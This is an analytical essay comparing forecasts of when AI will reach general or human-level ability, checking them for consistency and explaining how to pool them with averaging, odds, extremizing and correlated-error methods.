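The next table sorts the latest forecasts of each kind by event, from particular skills to effects on the whole economy. The entry for general AI comes from Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which has about 1,900 forecasters. The figure for growth five years after AGI comes from a question with only 35.

| Event | Forecaster | Central forecast | Made in |
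|---|---|---|---|
| AI does eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | LEAP experts | 2030 | spring 2026 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Lifland and colleagues | 2027 | November 2026 |
| General AI, by the site's own tests | Metaculus | April 2030 | late 2026 |
| AI can do every cognitive task | Crox's rerun of the Full Takeoff Model | about 2030 | early 2025 |
| AI beats top experts at virtually every cognitive task | Lifland and colleagues | 35–65% before 2028 | November 2026 |
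| AGI, by LEAP's definition | LEAP experts | 2050 | spring 2026 |
| HLMI | Grace and colleagues' respondents | 2047 | late 2023 |
| Full automation of labor | Grace and colleagues' respondents | 2116 | late 2023 |
| World growth above 30% a year | Roodman's curve | about 2040 | 2020 |
| World growth five years after AGI | Metaculus | 7.4% a year | mid-2026 |
| US growth in the late 2040s, after rapid AI progress by 2030 | Karger and colleagues' economists | 3.5% a year | 2026 |

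Several of these forecasts are conditional. Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, and the LEAP date applies only if AGI arrives before 2100. These conditions can matter as much as definitions. For example, a reader who thinks there is a 25% chance of a slowdown that would prevent the event before 2028 should lower the 35–65% to about 26–49%.

### Which gaps are contradictions

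If one event can't happen without another, it can't come first. The harder event must therefore have the lower probability in every year:

P(harder event by year t) ≤ P(easier event by year t)

A forecast that breaks this rule is inconsistent, and two forecasters whose numbers break it can't both be right. A gap in the allowed direction is consistent, but it implies a claim about how long the second event takes to follow the first.

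The 2023 table contains a violation. The brain-emulation model gives an 88% chance of success by 2100. An emulation that ran as cheaply as a human worker could do any cognitive task, so the chance of AI that can do the same should be at least about that high. Davidson's base rates put it at 20%. Nobody should want to average these two numbers, because accepting either one means rejecting the other. (Davidson meant his figure as a starting point before looking at evidence of this sort.)

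In the late-2026 table, the sharpest conflict is between LEAP's experts and Lifland and colleagues, who forecast AI that beats top experts at virtually every cognitive task. LEAP's definition of AGI sets a lower bar, which is beating the 90th-percentile professional at 90% of non-physical tasks. LEAP's event should therefore be at least as likely, except that LEAP also requires that the system be on sale and not cost too much, and that most panelists agree it exists. But LEAP's experts gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a 25% chance of arriving by 2039, which works out at about 20% by 2039. Lifland and colleagues give their harder event at least a 35% chance before 2028.

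Delays in selling the system or in persuading the panel might explain a few years of that gap, but hardly more than a decade. LEAP's experts answered six months before METR's report on Anthropic, and some would probably give earlier dates now, but a disagreement about how fast AI is improving would remain.

The LEAP date also seems inconsistent with the HLMI date. HLMI is the harder event because it covers physical tasks and requires machines to be cheaper than people. Yet the researchers surveyed in 2023 put it in 2047, while LEAP's experts, who had seen over two more years of progress, put the easier event in 2050, or around 2057 without the assumption that it arrives this century. The two groups include different kinds of people, and wording alone moved the HLMI date by 17 years in 2023, so the conflict may reflect how the surveys were done more than how AI is likely to progress.

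Metaculus' date of 2030 is compatible with LEAP's 2050, because a system could pass all of Metaculus' tests and still be worse than good professionals at much of their work. But anyone who accepts both dates has to believe that AI will take 20 years to close that gap.

The expert survey and the trend extrapolation disagree even when both forecast METR's time horizon. LEAP's median forecasts put the record at 80% success at 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 and eight hours by 2030. These forecasts imply a doubling about every seven months from the 1.5 hours on record when the survey opened, then one about every three years. Medians of separate questions don't combine exactly, but the slowdown is too large for that to explain it. Extrapolating from the 3.1 hours METR measured in May, with a doubling every four months, gives eight hours around October 2026. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about a work week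 suggests that the extrapolation was more accurate.

### Slow deployment and the 69-year gap

Forecasts of HLMI in 2047, full automation of labor in 2116 and economic growth of only a few percent a year can all be correct, though they look incompatible, if full automation is treated as requiring deployment, as Sarma and colleagues do.

Suppose machines can do every task in 2047, and firms hand over work at a steady pace until 2116, so that machines take over another 1/69 of all tasks each year. Suppose also that production needs every task in fixed proportions, that machines do their share at almost no cost, and that people spread out over the tasks that remain. When machines do a share s of the tasks, each remaining task gets 1/(1 − s) times as much labor, and output rises by the same factor. The growth this adds is

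(1/69) / (1 − s) = 1 / (years left until 2116)

The table adds 2% a year for growth from other causes.

| Year | Share of tasks done by machines | Added growth | Total growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2047 | 0% | 1.4% | 3.4% |
| 2067 | 29% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 2087 | 58% | 3.4% | 5.4% |
| 2107 | 87% | 11.1% | 13.1% |

Growth stays in single digits for about half a century and becomes explosive only around 2112. If the same 69-year handover had started in 2030, growth in the late 2040s would be about 4%, close to the 3.5% that the economists in Karger and colleagues' study expect after rapid AI progress. So an economist can forecast modest growth and an AI researcher can forecast HLMI by mid-century without disagreeing. Sarma and colleagues make the same point about a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045.

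The result depends on the model. With GATE's default settings, each step of automation adds roughly two and a half times as much, which would put initial growth near 6%. The 69 years are a bigger difficulty. HLMI by definition does the work better and more cheaply, so a firm that kept its human workers would be paying more for a worse product while its competitors switched. This explanation works only if AI spreads about half as fast as electricity did in American manufacturing.

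Also, slow deployment fits the survey only if many respondents ignored the instruction to think about feasibility rather than adoption. If they followed it, the rule about harder events applies, and the two dates contradict each other.

### Agreement on direction

The forecasts in the late-2026 table don't agree on a date, even for similar events. Crox's rerun and the AI Futures Project put AI that can do nearly all cognitive work around 2030 or sooner, while LEAP's experts put a weaker version around 2050. But 80,000 Hours found that every group it reviewed had shortened its estimates in recent years.

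In their April 2026 report for RAND, Sarma and colleagues note that surveys, prediction markets and compute models have all moved toward earlier dates, and conclude that "the consistency of this shift across independent methods strengthens the signal". Elsewhere in the report, they advise decision-makers not to treat the forecasts as independent data points to average, and suggest asking which view of technological change lies behind each one.

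The advice not to average dependent forecasts is sound, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that their revisions confirm each other. Whatever links the forecasts' dates will usually link changes in those dates, so the revisions are probably too dependent as well. Sarma and colleagues also count an outside European assessment as part of the convergence, although they describe it as reviewing the same evidence. They are more careful about investment, warning that companies' spending and bold forecasts can reinforce each other without being independent confirmation.

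Several forecasts shifted together, which suggests that something about AI, or what people knew about it, had changed. A change in who answered might explain a shift in the survey date alone, and a spreadsheet edit might explain a shift in one compute model alone, but such local explanations are unlikely when several forecasts move. The common shift is much weaker evidence that the new dates are right.

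The forecasts have also moved in both directions. Metaculus has an easier question on "weakly general" AI, which requires one system that can, among other things, solve the math section of a college entrance exam from a picture and explore all 24 rooms of a hard video game. The table shows the median forecast for both questions at several times.

| When | General AI | Weakly general AI |
|---|---|---|
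| October 2022 | 2039 | – |
| By early 2025 | April 2030 | December 2026 |
| October 2025 | June 2033 | October 2027 |
| Mid-2026 | November 2030 | September 2027 |
| Late 2026 | April 2030 | – |

The 2022 figure comes from Epoch AI's review, and the October 2025 figures are on the easier question's page, by Anthony (2020). The older figures come from earlier copies of Metaculus' page on general AI and of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. By then, the easier question's median had already moved from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*.

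The crowd's forecast date for general AI came forward by about nine years after 2022, moved back by three years in 2025, and by late 2026 had returned to within two weeks of where it stood in early 2025. Between early 2025 and late 2026, METR's record time horizon rose from under an hour to about a work week. If the crowd's early-2025 forecast was well founded, the crowd had already expected progress of roughly that speed.

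### Three explanations of the common shift

One explanation is that the forecasters all saw the same news. If so, forecasts should jump soon after public events, regardless of the exact question. The survey dates fit this, as they barely moved between 2016 and 2022 and then jumped after ChatGPT. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues said they had moved their dates earlier because of METR's new measurements, newly tested models and the booming revenue of coding agents, all of which anyone following AI could see. Their group's November change came mainly from one METR report.

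Forecasters should react to news, but when three groups change their forecasts after the same release, they are all interpreting one piece of evidence. The later interpretations can only show that the first group didn't misread it.

A second explanation is that forecasters copy one another, which should pull their dates together over time. Some have clearly been influenced by others. Metaculus lists the November post by Lifland and colleagues among the factors that bring its date forward. Kokotajlo and colleagues gave some weight to predictions by researchers at AI companies. In August, Kokotajlo partly deferred to his colleagues on how fast AI's help with coding was growing.

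The dates haven't converged, though. Metaculus and the survey of AI researchers were 20 years apart in the 2023 review, and Metaculus and LEAP's experts are 20 years apart now. Compared with the time remaining, the gap has grown. In late 2022 the researchers expected to wait about twice as long as the Metaculus crowd, and LEAP's experts now expect to wait about seven times as long. Even Kokotajlo and Lifland, who use the same model, stayed roughly two years apart through the April and August revisions. A reader commented under Lifland and colleagues' August update that the two were drifting apart in relative terms, and one of the forecasters called this "somewhat concerning". So copying probably has a small effect on individual forecasts but doesn't explain most of the shift.

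The third explanation is that the earlier forecasts shared a mistake that forecasters have since corrected. If so, fixing the mistake alone should reproduce the new dates, and for compute forecasts it largely does. Correcting the growth of effective compute moved the worked example in the previous section from 2042 to 2032. Crox brought Davidson's model to about 2030 with the same correction and just one other change, a lower training requirement.

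The explanation works less well for surveys, because in 2023 respondents moved HLMI much earlier without moving the narrower technical milestones to match.

If the same mistake still affected forecasts, short-term predictions should keep coming out too low. Epoch AI checked forecasts of 2025 results on benchmarks related to AI research and found that the median was mostly right. But half of those forecasters expected HLMI by 2030, so they may never have shared the error. Forecasts for 2026 were less accurate, since time horizons and AI's speed-up of research at Anthropic exceeded what LEAP's experts and the AI Futures Project had expected.

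These explanations can all be partly true, and none of them implies that the common shift independently confirms the new dates. The third counts against that reading, since compute forecasts that moved together because they had all been wrong for the same reason are evidence of correlated errors.

### Why revisions should be unpredictable

Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that AI will do all cognitive work by 2040, but feels sure that next year's news will push her to 60%. She already has reason to believe 60%, so she should say 60% now. More generally, her probability today should equal the average of the probabilities she might hold next year, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If she says 40% and sees an even chance of rising to 60%, she must also see an even chance of falling, on average, to 20%.

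So a careful forecaster can't know in advance which way she will revise on average, but she may still expect to go up more often than down. For example, she might think there is a 90% chance of mildly encouraging news that takes her from 40% to 43%, and a 10% chance of a serious setback that takes her to 13%. Her average forecast would still be 40%, since 0.9 × 43 + 0.1 × 13 = 40. If the odds stayed about the same, four small rises in a row would be quite likely, and an observer who saw only those rises might wrongly accuse her of being slow to update.

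Large rises are harder to reconcile with good calibration. A well-calibrated forecaster who starts at probability p has at most a p/q chance of ever reaching a higher probability q. Suppose she starts at 20%. The event should happen in half the cases where she reaches 50%. If she reached 50% in more than 40% of cases, the event would happen more than 20% of the time, so her first forecast would have been too low.

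Under this limit, some of the famous shifts look less dramatic. In 2022, Metaculus forecasters gave general AI a 29% chance by 2030, and the chance is now close to 50%. A calibrated crowd would make a shift that large at most about 58% of the time. The survey of AI researchers gave HLMI a 40% chance by 2050 in 2022 and slightly over 50% in 2023, a shift that would happen at most about 77% of the time. The survey's median moved 13 years because the combined curve is nearly flat in the middle, so a small change in probability moves the median by many years. By contrast, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Model gave the speed-up at Anthropic less than a 4% chance, which is a serious problem for the model if METR's estimate is right.

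Unlike a probability, a median date can drift predictably even when the forecaster has made no mistake. If someone thinks AI has a 5% chance of arriving in any given year, her median is always about 13.5 years away, so it moves one year later each year that AI doesn't arrive. The median for weakly general AI moved from December 2026 to October 2027 in this way as the first date drew near. Because of this drift, moving a median earlier takes stronger evidence than moving it later by the same amount.

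If a forecaster's revisions are predictably toward earlier dates, she is adjusting too slowly, and her current date is probably still too late. But the evidence for such a pattern is thin. The survey's HLMI date hardly moved in one of the two intervals between rounds, and the Metaculus forecast has moved in both directions.

Kokotajlo has also revised his forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reports that his median for an intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing the scenario. By the end of 2025 he put even the automated coder, an earlier milestone, in late 2029. In April and again in August he moved that date earlier, before his group's sharp change in November. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, three in a row would go the same way a quarter of the time.

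A group's median can also move predictably even when every forecaster is reasonable. Some Metaculus users don't return for months, so the median still includes old opinions and will move when those users update. The newest forecasts, from people who have just looked at the evidence, should then be a better guide to where the median is heading than its current value.

Someone convinced that forecasts will keep moving earlier should adjust for that once, by choosing an earlier date now, but should not be any more certain of that date as a result. A forecaster who has had to move her date by a decade within a couple of years has learned that her earlier curve was too narrow or in the wrong place, and she should now use a wider one.

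## Ways to combine the forecasts into one

Pooling means combining several probabilities for one event into a single number. There are many pooling formulas, and each is right only when the forecasts are related in a particular way. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, simulated worlds where they controlled how two forecasts arose, then checked which formula gave the true probability. For forecasts of 30% and 80%, the three formulas most relevant to AI timelines give 55%, 57% and 63%, and each is exactly right in some world.

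### Averaging probabilities or odds

The weighted average is

P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

where each p is one forecast's probability and the weights w add up to 1. Tammet and colleagues show that it is exact when the forecasts describe alternative cases, only one of which applies, and each weight is the chance of that case. Suppose a claim about "Cambridge" is 30% likely if it concerns one city of that name and 80% likely if it concerns the other. A listener who finds both readings equally plausible should say 55%. A reader of AI forecasts is in the same position if she thinks that one of two rival theories of AI progress is right and can't tell which.

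Averaging probabilities year by year also lets extreme forecasts keep some influence. If one forecast with a weight of a third gives a 30% chance by 2030, the average is at least 10%. But when forecasts agree, the average is never higher than the probability they share, even if they are independent. Three forecasts of 80% average to 80% whether they are independent or copies of one forecast.

The geometric mean of odds works with o = p/(1 − p), the odds for each forecast:

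pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

Taking the geometric mean of the odds is the same as averaging their logarithms. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the reason for using logarithms. If forecasters start from a common prior, each one's log-odds are the prior's log-odds plus the strength of the evidence that forecaster has seen. The pooled figure is therefore what someone would believe after seeing evidence of average strength. It is exactly right when everyone has seen the same evidence. In its 2023 review, Epoch AI averaged the probabilities from the models and took the geometric mean of the odds from the judgments.

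The plain average of probabilities and the geometric mean of odds differ most when one forecast is extreme. *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers one expert who says 10% and another who says 1%, with no way to tell which to trust. The plain average is 5.5%, and the geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%. The post recommends the plain average, which is right if one expert is correct and the other isn't. If both are partly right, the choice is less obvious. The 1% forecast should lower the combined figure a lot if that expert has inside knowledge, but not if the expert is overconfident, and the forecast alone doesn't show which is true.

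### Pushing the average outward

Suppose two forecasters both start at 50%. Each then sees different evidence and moves to 80%, which is odds of 4 to 1. If the evidence is independent, the odds multiply to 16 to 1, or 94%. Both kinds of average stay at 80%, which is too timid. The usual remedy is "extremizing", which means raising the pooled odds to a power:

pooled odds = (geometric mean of odds)^a

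One way to combine forecasts is to average their log odds and multiply the result by a number, a. With a starting point of 50%, a should be 1 if all n forecasters saw the same evidence and n if each saw independent evidence. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) built a formula with one adjustable number of this kind in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*. It beat several widely used methods on predictions of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 experts.

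Real forecasters usually share some but not all of their evidence. Tammet and colleagues simulated two reports, each based on one shared and one private observation. The best value of a was about 1.2, but no single value was exactly right, because the correct adjustment depends on which way the shared observation points in each case.

They measured the loss from using a wrong formula with a bettor who splits all her money between "yes" and "no" at even odds, in proportion to the pooled probability. The table converts their results into the share of her money she loses per bet, compared with a bettor who knows the true probability.

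| How the two reports arise | Average of probabilities | Geometric mean of odds | Multiplying the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only one of them applies | 0% | 0.1% | 5.7% |
| Independent evidence | 6.0% | 4.7% | 0% |
| Both doubly overconfident (in log-odds) | 1.0% | 0% | 7.9% |

Multiplying the odds is best for independent evidence and worst in the other two cases. A forecaster who doesn't know how the reports arose limits her losses by using the geometric mean.

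The formula above pushes the average away from 50%, which makes sense only if the forecasters' prior was 50%. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) finds that, when the prior is known, pushing the average away from it performs better in the worst case than any method that ignores the prior. The proof assumes, roughly, that each extra expert adds less than the last. Few people would have a prior of 50% for AI arriving by a near date, so the formula can push the average the wrong way.

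### Bayesian combination with correlated errors

A Bayesian starts from the sizes of the forecasts' errors and the correlation between them, then works out what the true value probably is. With bell-shaped errors and no strong prior, the best combination of two forecast dates is a weighted average. If A and B typically miss by σA and σB years, and their errors have correlation r, then

weight on A = (σB² − rσAσB) / (σA² + σB² − 2rσAσB)

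and B gets the rest. Suppose A says 2040 and typically misses by 5 years, while B says 2060 and typically misses by 10.

| Correlation of errors | Weight on A | Weight on B | Combined date | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 2044 | 4.5 years |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 2040 | 5.0 years |
| 0.8 | 1.33 | −0.33 | 2033 | 4.5 years |

If the errors are strongly correlated and B's are twice as large, B tends to miss in the same direction as A and by more. B being 20 years later than A then suggests that both are late, which is why the combined forecast in the last row, 2033, is earlier than either.

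*Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* also found this sensitivity to dependence. It makes the method hard to use for human-level AI, where σ and r are guesses. In the example, a different guess about r moves the date by up to 11 years. If we have no reason to think that one forecast is more accurate than another, or that some pairs are more alike than others, the formula gives equal weights whatever r is. Dependence then affects only the typical error, through the effective number of sources.

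Shared information, the subject of *Combining Overlapping Information*, can also bias the average. Suppose ten people estimate how often a bent coin lands heads. All ten saw the same 10 tosses, 7 of which were heads, and each also saw 10 private tosses. The 100 private tosses included 50 heads, which makes 57 heads in 110 tosses, so the best estimate is about 52%. But if each person reports the share of heads in the 20 tosses they saw, the average report is 60%, because the average counts the shared tosses ten times.

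If an analyst knows who saw what, she can count the shared tosses once. Usually she doesn't know. Palley and Soll, in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information is Shared*, get around this by asking each person for a second number, the average they expect everyone else to give. In the coin example, everyone knows that the others saw the 7 heads, and expects the others' private tosses to match their own best estimate. Their predictions of the average would come to about 65%. The gap between 65% and 60% reveals how strongly the shared tosses are pulling on the reports. The simplest correction, called minimal pivoting, moves the average away from the prediction by the size of the gap:

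corrected estimate = average report + (average report − average prediction)

This gives 55%, much closer to 52%. An analyst who also knew that each person had as many shared tosses as private ones could recover 52% exactly.

In experiments with 72 coins, people's answers drifted toward 50%, perhaps because they expected coins to be fair. As a result, pivoting helped most with nearly fair coins, while extremizing should help most with very biased ones. *Neutral Pivoting* (Rilling, 2024) proposes a more aggressive version of the correction and notes that shared information can bias even the average of a large, skilled crowd. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* argues that double-counting shared information is only part of the problem, since a weighted average also gives too little weight to what each person alone knows and ends up underconfident.

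The same correction would suit surveys of AI researchers. If their average date were 2047 and they expected their colleagues to say 2043, minimal pivoting would give 2051. But timeline surveys would first have to ask researchers what they expect their colleagues to say.

### Pooling Karnofsky's sources for 2036

*Red Teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI Timelines*, a 2022 contest entry by Vasco Grilo and Simon Holm, uses only three of the nine pieces linked in Karnofsky's table, the ones that gave probabilities for particular years. The probabilities they took from these for transformative AI by 2036 were 25% from the survey of AI researchers, 18% from biological anchors and 8% from Davidson's base rates.

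The plain average of the three forecasts, 25%, 18% and 8%, is 17.0%. Their odds are 0.333, 0.220 and 0.087, and the geometric mean of these odds is 0.185, which converts to a pooled probability of 15.6%.

The survey respondents answered in 2016, four years before Cotra's biological anchors report, so they can't have copied it. But both forecasts could reflect the same visible progress in computing and machine learning. If we treat the two as one source, we average them first, which gives 21.5%, and then average that with 8%, which gives 14.8%. Even this extreme assumption about dependence lowers the result by only about two points.

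Other choices matter far more, as the rest of this table shows.

| Method | Chance by 2036 |
|---|---|
| Average | 17.0% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 15.6% |
| Average, with the survey and biological anchors grouped | 14.8% |
| Geometric mean pushed away from 50%, a = 1.5 | 7.4% |
| Geometric mean pushed away from 8%, a = 1.5 | 21.3% |
| Base rates as the prior, the other two as independent evidence | 45.7% |

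The last row treats base rates as a starting point, as Davidson does. The survey multiplies the base-rate odds by 3.8, and biological anchors multiply them by 2.5. If the two are independent evidence, both factors apply and the result is 46%, which is higher than any of the three forecasts. Few people would accept 46%, because the survey respondents and Cotra were looking at much of the same evidence. Anyone who rejects it for that reason should also reject the claim that the sources confirm each other.

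When we average the three forecasts, dependence between them mainly affects how sure we can be of the result. Their log-odds typically differ by 0.69, but this spread reflects only the errors they don't share. For a given spread, the more correlated the errors are, the larger the shared error must be. The table gives a rough 90% range for the probability that someone with much better evidence would hold.

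| Correlation of errors | Pooled probability | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.6% | 9–26% |
| 0.5 | 15.6% | 5–41% |
| 0.8 | 15.6% | 2–66% |

Someone betting on 2036 should average over the whole range, which gives about 16% in the first row and 22% in the last. The bet changes modestly between the rows, but how far she should move on new evidence changes a lot. News that pushed her to 40% would be very surprising if the sources were independent, but quite ordinary if their correlation were 0.8. Cotra's view supports the wider ranges, since she thought anything from about 2% to 45% by 2036 could be defensible, a bigger spread than the one between the three sources.

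### What else the red-team exercise found

Grilo and Holm went beyond single years. They fitted a smooth curve to each forecast, using its figures for 2036 and 2100, and then combined the curves in two ways. In both, narrower curves got more weight, which gave 65% to biological anchors, 30% to the survey and 5% to the base rates. One way was to average the curves. The other was to build a single new curve with the standard formula for independent errors, in which

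1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂² + 1/σ₃²

| | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey, fitted curve | 25% | 41% | 69% |
| Biological anchors, fitted curve | 18% | 40% | 80% |
| Base rates, fitted curve | 8% | 11% | 18% |
| Average of the curves | 19% | 39% | 74% |
| Independent-errors curve | 8% | 27% | 77% |
| Karnofsky | over 10% | about 50% | about two thirds |

The independent-errors curve gives 8% by 2036, although the two sources with 95% of the weight gave 18% and 25%. The published percentages imply that the fitted curves had spreads (σ) of about 55, 36 and 131 years. The formula combines these into a curve centered in the late 2070s with a spread of about 29 years, narrower than any of them, so little of its probability falls by 2036. An unjustified assumption of independence can therefore make an early arrival look unlikely even when most of the sources give it a substantial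 probability.

They also fitted curves with a definite first and last year and combined them by keeping only the years that all three curves covered. The result matched the biological anchors curve in every year they reported, so the survey and the base rates had no effect on it.

The fitted curves can also be wrong between the two points they pass through. The one for biological anchors reaches 50% around 2069, though Cotra's median was about 2050. Grilo and Holm acknowledge that their 2060 figures are less accurate, and this inaccuracy explains much of the gap between their 11–42% for that year and Karnofsky's 50%. When they took the 2060 probabilities directly from the sources, they found 49% for the survey and over 50% for biological anchors. They concluded that Karnofsky's forecast was reasonable and described their calculation as mainly a sense check.

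They also recommended that Karnofsky state how much weight each source received. If the survey and biological anchors counted equally, a weight of about 15% on the base rates would give his two thirds by 2100. The same weights give roughly 47% by 2060 and 17% by 2036, close to what he wrote. But other weights would fit about as well, and he may not have used weights at all.

### One model, with each shared number drawn once

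A forecaster can rebuild the forecasts inside one model instead of combining them once they are finished. She lists each forecast's inputs and marks those that appear in more than one forecast, such as the growth of effective compute. She then runs the model thousands of times. In each run, she draws one value for each shared input and uses it in every forecast that depends on it.

In an invented example, forecast A requires six more orders of magnitude of effective compute and forecast B requires five. Effective compute is equally likely to grow by half an order of magnitude a year or by a whole one. The wait is then 12 or 6 years under A and 10 or 5 years under B. The forecaster averages A's and B's waits in each run.

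| | Possible average waits | Chance of six years or less |
|---|---|---|
| Growth drawn separately for A and B | 11, 8.5, 8 or 5.5 years | 25% |
| Growth drawn once | 11 or 5.5 years | 50% |

Drawing growth separately for A and B can make it fast for one and slow for the other in the same run, which is impossible because both depend on the same growth rate. These runs add results to the middle of the range and make the combined forecast look more certain than it is.

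Averaging the two forecasts' probabilities would also give 50% here, so a single model isn't needed to avoid this error. Its advantage is that the forecaster can update it when new data arrive. If the data show that compute is growing quickly, the forecaster removes the runs with slow growth, and both forecasts move earlier by the right amount. An average of published curves can't be updated this way, because the curves don't include the inputs.

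The single model can also combine several arguments for the same claim. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two routes could lead to human-level AI by some date. Both need compute to keep growing, which has a 60% chance, and each then has a separate 50% chance of working, so each route alone has a 30% chance. If we treated them as independent, the chance that at least one works would be 51%. But if compute keeps growing, that chance is 75%, so counting the shared condition once gives 0.6 × 0.75 = 45%. Tammet and colleagues show that with three or more arguments, it isn't enough to know how much each pair overlaps, so the forecaster has to keep track of which premises each argument uses. In their example, combining three arguments one pair at a time gave 83% when the right answer was 90%.

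The AI Futures Model already partly combines inputs in a single model, since its three ways of setting the requirement use one projection of effective compute. Surveys are harder to include because respondents don't list their inputs. A forecaster can treat a survey date as a noisy estimate of the true date, with errors that depend on the shared inputs, but she has to guess how strong that dependence is. A single model also has a single structure, so if the modeler leaves out something such as a government-imposed pause, every run leaves it out and the results won't show the omission.

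### A chain in which each source supplies one link

The other option is to use each source to estimate one step of the forecast, instead of a date, and multiply the estimates. Trends in compute and time horizons are good evidence about what AI will be able to do and when. Experts who know a field can judge whether those abilities would be enough to do the work. Economists study how quickly firms adopt new technology and how output responds.

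Suppose the event is that AI does most of today's cognitive work by 2040. All the numbers here are invented:

1. From capability trends, there is a 50% chance that AI can reliably complete year-long projects by 2028 and a further 30% chance that it first does so in 2033. There is a 20% chance that it comes too late to matter.
2. Experts give a 60% chance that such AI could do nearly any cognitive job.
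3. From economic evidence, there is a 70% chance that firms would have handed over most of the work by 2040 if they had 12 years, and a 50% chance if they had seven.

P = 0.6 × (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 30%

The forecaster can then see which disagreements matter.

| Change to the chain | Chance by 2040 |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| Slower trends (30% by 2028, 40% in 2033) | 25% |
| Experts 90% sure that the ability is enough | 45% |
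| Slower firms (40% and 20%) | 16% |

With these numbers, a five-year delay in capability matters less than doubts about whether the capability is enough or how fast firms would act. Most published timelines focus on when the capability will arrive.

A chain also helps explain the gap that Hadshar found between the superforecasters' 13% for 2070 and the 53% implied by their compute estimates. The calculation behind the 53% left out the second link, the chance that enough compute would produce AI able to replace human labor cheaply. If the superforecasters were being consistent, they put that chance at about one in four.

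The probability of each link in a chain has to be conditional on the links before it. Imagine two equally likely worlds. In the fast one, the first two links each have a 90% chance, and in the slow one each has a 30% chance. Estimating the links separately gives 60% for both, and multiplying them gives 36%. The right answer is the average of 81% and 9%, or 45%. This error can grow with more links, so long chains of plausible doubts tend to give probabilities that are too low. Chains also leave out other routes to the same outcome. In the example above, AI that wasn't good enough at first might improve and still take over the work by 2040. Giving that a 10% chance adds 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.1, or about three percentage points.

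Sources may disagree about a single link. If the final event were explosive growth, the last link would depend on whether GATE or the economists in Karger and colleagues' study are closer to the truth about how capable AI affects growth. They can't both be right, so it makes sense to use the plain weighted average for that link alone.

### Objections to pooling at all

Grilo and Holm point out that the sources are hard to combine because they describe different events. They broadly accept Karnofsky's reply that this only makes the pooled probability too low, but they wanted him to justify calling the issue minor, since the gap could be large if science-automating AI comes much earlier than the rest. A chain handles this by including the delay between events as one of its links. Averaging forecasts of HLMI and explosive growth ignores that delay, so the result isn't the probability of any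 specific event.

Some sources may not be forecasts that can be averaged. Karnofsky argued that biological anchors are useful for bounding timelines, not pinpointing them. A bound limits the answer without estimating it, so it should rule out parts of the pooled curve instead of getting a weight in the average.

Another common objection is that a pooled number looks objective but depends on someone's choice of what to include and how much each item counts. Equal weights don't avoid this, because listing two compute forecasts and one survey gives compute two thirds of the total weight. However, a person who reads all the sources and announces an overall judgment is also using weights, and nobody can inspect those. Publishing the weights lets a critic change them. For 2036, any weighted average of the three sources falls between 8% and 25%, which limits how much the choice of weights can matter.

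The lack of resolved cases is a harder problem. Satopää and colleagues could check their formula against 69 past events, but no forecasts of human-level AI have resolved to show how far to push an average or which source deserves more weight. Forecasters could calibrate on questions that resolve within a year, such as the next record time horizon. That would identify people who are good at reading short-term trends, but they may not be good at judging what happens when AI can do most research.

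Forecasters could also choose a formula for its worst case, as *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* does, and accept a less accurate answer in return for a limit on how bad it can be. This works for choosing between formulas, but it doesn't show how much the sources share. Tammet and colleagues leave that open too, since their simulations take the relationship between the reports as known. For AI timelines, a forecaster has to estimate how much the sources share by tracing their inputs, and should publish the pooled probability for several values of the correlation instead of choosing one.
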